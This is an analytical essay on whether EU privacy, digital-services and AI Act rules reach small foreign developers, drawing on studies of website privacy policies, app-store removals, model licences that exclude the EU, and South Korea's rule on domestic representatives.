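Frankenreiter tested the theory on the privacy policies of 693 websites, collected weekly where possible from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and had operators outside the EU. The GDPR took effect in May 2018. Google and Facebook rewrote their policies for users worldwide, but 133 of the 357 sites added no new text between April and July 2018.

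He also had 150 of the American policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to have data deleted. By October 2018, only 10 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for American users, while 52 did for Europeans. Fifty-eight sites gave Europeans better terms than Americans. Compliance was incomplete even in Europe, where 73 of 96 sites met more than half of the requirements.

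Seventy of the American sites had strengthened their policies for at least some users. Among these, sites with more visitors were more likely to give everyone the same rights. The cost theory predicts the opposite, because a large site can more easily afford to run two systems. The share of visitors from Europe made no clear difference. Frankenreiter suggests that some companies extended the rights for publicity or to build a brand known for privacy. A little-known small developer has less to gain from either. However, his sample contains only popular websites, and companies may not do what their policies promise.

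*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers visited 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries. Of the 420 sites that loaded in all ten, 119 (28%) showed a cookie banner everywhere and 97 showed none anywhere. Most of the others showed banners in only two or three countries, almost always including Germany and Spain, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*.

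Visitors from those two countries also encountered an average of 4.8 trackers per site, against 9.7 for visitors from the other eight. The researchers call this a "Brussels shield" because EU law protects people in Europe much more than anyone else. They still count the 28% as a moderate Brussels effect, but that figure probably overstates the effect on small companies, for the same reason that Frankenreiter's results do.

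Less prominent sites may treat all visitors alike. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2021) reports on visits from 18 locations in January 2019 to the 100 most popular sites in each of several countries. Whether a site showed a notice depended mainly on its country domain, such as .de, rather than the visitor's location. On this evidence, a small site applies its home market's practices to everyone, so a German visitor to a site aimed at Americans sees the same notice, if any, as an American.

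Where the GDPR's protection did spread beyond European audiences, it may not have lasted. An analysis on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, counted how many other companies' domains each website contacted. After the GDPR took effect, the number fell by 8.1% on sites with European audiences and 2.4% on others. It returned to its old level after about four months on the other sites and 22 months on those with European audiences.

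### Websites and apps that left Europe

American local newspapers were among the first businesses to leave the EU market. About a third of the 100 largest US newspapers blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect, and more than 1,000 news sites were still unavailable in August 2018, according to Reints (2018) in *These Major U.S. News Sites Are Blocked in the EU*. Lee Enterprises, a newspaper chain, called its European traffic "de minimis", or too small to matter. A year after the law took effect, 42% of US news sites still blocked Europeans and 9% offered them limited service, according to a count reported in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (2019).

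These publishers were not tiny, and several belonged to large chains, but they had few European readers and little European advertising. Many small AI developers also have few users and little revenue in Europe.

The evidence on apps shows larger effects but is less reliable. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and find that the rate at which new apps entered the store fell by half. They estimate that the law cut total app use by about a third in the long run.

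Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, reply that Google removed many of those apps. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then began its first large purge of outdated ones. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar collapse. Its app count held steady in the second quarter of 2018 and then slipped from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, continuing an earlier decline.

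The Apple comparison seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. Europe also brought in less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, and a developer worried about the GDPR could have withdrawn only from Europe. Kollnig and Binns accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, but they think outsiders cannot say how many without data that only Google has.

### What researchers expected of the AI Act

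Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They expected parts of the proposal to spread through companies' products and other countries' laws. They thought the effect on products was most likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

Their expectations varied by duty and by product:

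| More likely to spread through products | Less likely |
|---|---|
| Risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Labels telling people that they are dealing with AI (a "modest chance") |
| Medical devices, some worker management systems, certain legal software, some biometric systems | Credit scoring and many government systems, which tend to differ by region |
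| | Bans on particular uses (a "small chance") |

Companies apply EU rules outside Europe mainly because keeping two versions of a product is expensive. If a rule affects an early design decision, the company has to split development and maintain both versions in parallel, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". Documentation and risk management for a medical device are hard to do for Europe alone, whereas a label on a chatbot is easy to limit to one region.

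The European Commission estimated that complying with the EU AI Act would add 6–10% to the investment needed to develop a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Much of that is a one-off cost, which a company with 30 customers cannot spread as widely as one with 30,000.

Nobody can yet check most of these predictions, because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027. But Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, and they expected the developers of those models to want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. These defaults are the most plausible way for the Act to reach small developers who have never read it. A two-person studio in Brazil that rents a large American model gets whatever documentation and safeguards the supplier prepared with Europe in mind,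 though it would still be responsible for its own product.

### Withheld models and missing signatures

Several large companies have delayed AI products in Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Apple held back Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and released them there in 2025. The AI Act was not the obstacle in either case.

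Some developers' licences exclude users in the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models (2024) grants people living in the EU and companies based there no rights over the versions that can process images, though they may use products built with those versions. Tencent, a Chinese technology group, has licences for some of its Hunyuan models that do not apply at all in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

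These clauses matter to small developers who build on the models. An American start-up may use Llama 3.2 in an app for Europeans, but a start-up that uses one of the restricted Hunyuan models would break its licence by serving them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company also counts as a model's provider if it puts a product containing the model on the EU market when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU. A small firm could therefore take on duties meant for the company that trained the model, without having the information to fulfil them.

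The Commission's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show compliance. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Cohere from Canada. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers were not on the list, although their open models are among those small companies use most. The smaller foreign signatories, such as Writer in San Francisco and Bria in Israel, sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers are likely to ask about compliance. An independent developer who posts a model online for free has no such customers and therefore has little reason to sign.

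### Terms set by app stores and customers

A developer abroad may first encounter EU rules in a form on Apple's website. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect and display contact details for traders who sell to people in the EU. Under Apple's *Manage European Union Digital Services Act trader requirements*, anyone who runs an app as a business must give an address, phone number and email address, upload documents that prove them, and certify that they offer only products that comply with EU law. Developers who do not distribute in the EU still have to declare whether they are traders.

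When the deadline passed in February 2025, Apple removed more than 135,000 apps from its EU stores, according to ProPakistani's *Apple Hits EU App Stores With the Biggest Mass Removal of Apps* (2025), which cites a count by the analytics firm Appfigures. No regulator in the cases above has cut off nearly as many services. Some of the apps were probably abandoned, so the number of developers who noticed may have been much smaller.

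App stores are good at enforcing simple formalities. Apple can automatically check whether a developer's phone number is missing, without making a legal judgment, whereas Apple and Google declined to judge whether DeepSeek's data transfers were lawful. Apple also asks developers to certify that they follow EU law, but a dishonest developer can certify this falsely.

Even formalities drive some small developers away. Heise's *Missing retailer information* reports that some, mostly Americans, said they would rather leave the EU stores than publish their home address. Apple's instructions allow a post office box, so some of them may have misunderstood the requirement. Other developers want to comply but cannot. In *DSA Trader Verification "In Review" for 49 Days* (2026), a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an AI skin-scanning app complained that Apple had approved the app in 148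 other countries while blocking it in all 27 EU states. Apple says it usually checks a trader's details in five working days. The post is only one developer's account, but if a regulator had caused a seven-week delay, it would at least have had to answer an appeal.

Corporate customers also pass on EU rules. Under the GDPR, a European business that lets a foreign company handle personal data for it must bind that company by contract to protect the data. Customers can add their own terms on audits, security and, increasingly, AI. A customer that sues under the contract avoids the penal rule because it is seeking compensation. If the contract names a European court, the developer will find it harder to argue later that the court had no jurisdiction. Most customers would cancel instead of suing, which costs them nothing.

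Nobody appears to have counted how often cloud hosts or customers impose such terms on small AI developers. This route probably works well for companies like the CV tool's maker, which sells to employers. It would do little about Clothoff or PimEyes, whose customers are private individuals who don't impose such terms.

### South Korea's rule on representatives

Other countries can also spread EU rules by copying them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It requires some AI companies without a Korean address to appoint a domestic representative. Yi (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What does a domestic representative do?"), a guide by a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, lists four triggers, any one of which is enough:

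- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won, roughly €6 million;
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine under one provision of the Act.

The first three exclude almost every small foreign actor. The CV company would need about ten times its sales to qualify. The fourth could apply to a small company, but only after the authorities had found and fined it. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires every foreign provider of a high-risk system, large or small, to appoint a representative.

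The Korean threshold seems more sensible for a regulator with limited staff because it focuses on companies worth pursuing. A small developer still has duties under the Act if its system falls into a regulated category, but the government has no local contact through whom to enforce them.

Even the large companies have been slow to appoint representatives. By August 2026 only Anthropic had registered one, according to ZDNet Korea, and the science ministry planned to meet the other foreign AI companies before the end of the year. The penalty for not appointing a representative is a flat 20 million won, which is trivial for any company large enough to be covered. The government has also prioritized guidance over punishment in the law's first year, Shim (2026) reports for the news agency Newspim.

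A second Korean rule, which also has size thresholds, may have more effect. On 18 November 2026 the country's competition authority told large foreign platforms, including Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, to appoint representatives for consumer disputes by 21 January. Companies that fail to do so may face immediate investigation (Lee, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*).

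Korea may not have taken the idea from Brussels. Yi traces the representative requirement to Korea's earlier laws on networks, telecommunications and personal data. Still, ZDNet Korea reported in August 2026 that the two systems are similar enough that Korean companies expect little extra burden at home from the EU's Act. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI instead let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules, which does not depend on the developer appointing a representative.

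A country can copy a law without enforcing it to the same degree. South Korea's privacy law requires consent to tracking much as the GDPR does, but *Global Web, Local Privacy?* found cookie banners on only 1.8% of the most popular Korean sites, while 75.9% connected to at least one tracker.

### The dispute over the Act's influence

Sceptics disagree about the AI Act's influence abroad. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo argues in *Why the AI Act Won't Trigger a Brussels Effect* that it won't have such an effect. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), expect the Act to have influence abroad but worry that its product safety rules are a poor way to protect fundamental rights. If other countries copied those rules, the EU could spread weaker protection than it wants.

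A third objection concerns the rule that covers AI output used in the EU. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, doubts that foreign providers can predict when the rule applies to them, or that it will work in practice, unless companies worldwide adopt the Act as their standard anyway. For a small developer this is circular, because the rule would work best if the Brussels effect had already happened.

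Defenders of the Brussels effect can best reply that counting companies understates it. Google and Facebook extended their new privacy policies worldwide, and together they reach more people than thousands of small sites combined. In AI, a few model developers supply many small ones, so a change by a supplier can reach products whose makers have never considered EU law. I find this persuasive for safeguards built into a model, but it does not help with duties that fall on the small company itself, such as testing whether its tool ranks women fairly.

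American opposition mainly affects those duties. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance complained about the GDPR's cost to small firms and said that some had found it easiest to block EU users. The same month, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules on American technology companies. EU legislators later delayed parts of the AI Act but gave other reasons, so American pressure may have had little to do with the delay.

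Pressure from home regulators and app stores probably matters more to companies deciding whether to comply than direct enforcement from abroad. AggregateIQ cooperated with the British regulator once Canadian regulators had taken up the case. An American developer who ignores a letter from the EU's AI Office can expect sympathy in Washington, and perhaps a right to sue if Congress passes one of the bills to shield American companies from foreign rules, but it would still need Apple's approval to sell an iPhone app in France.
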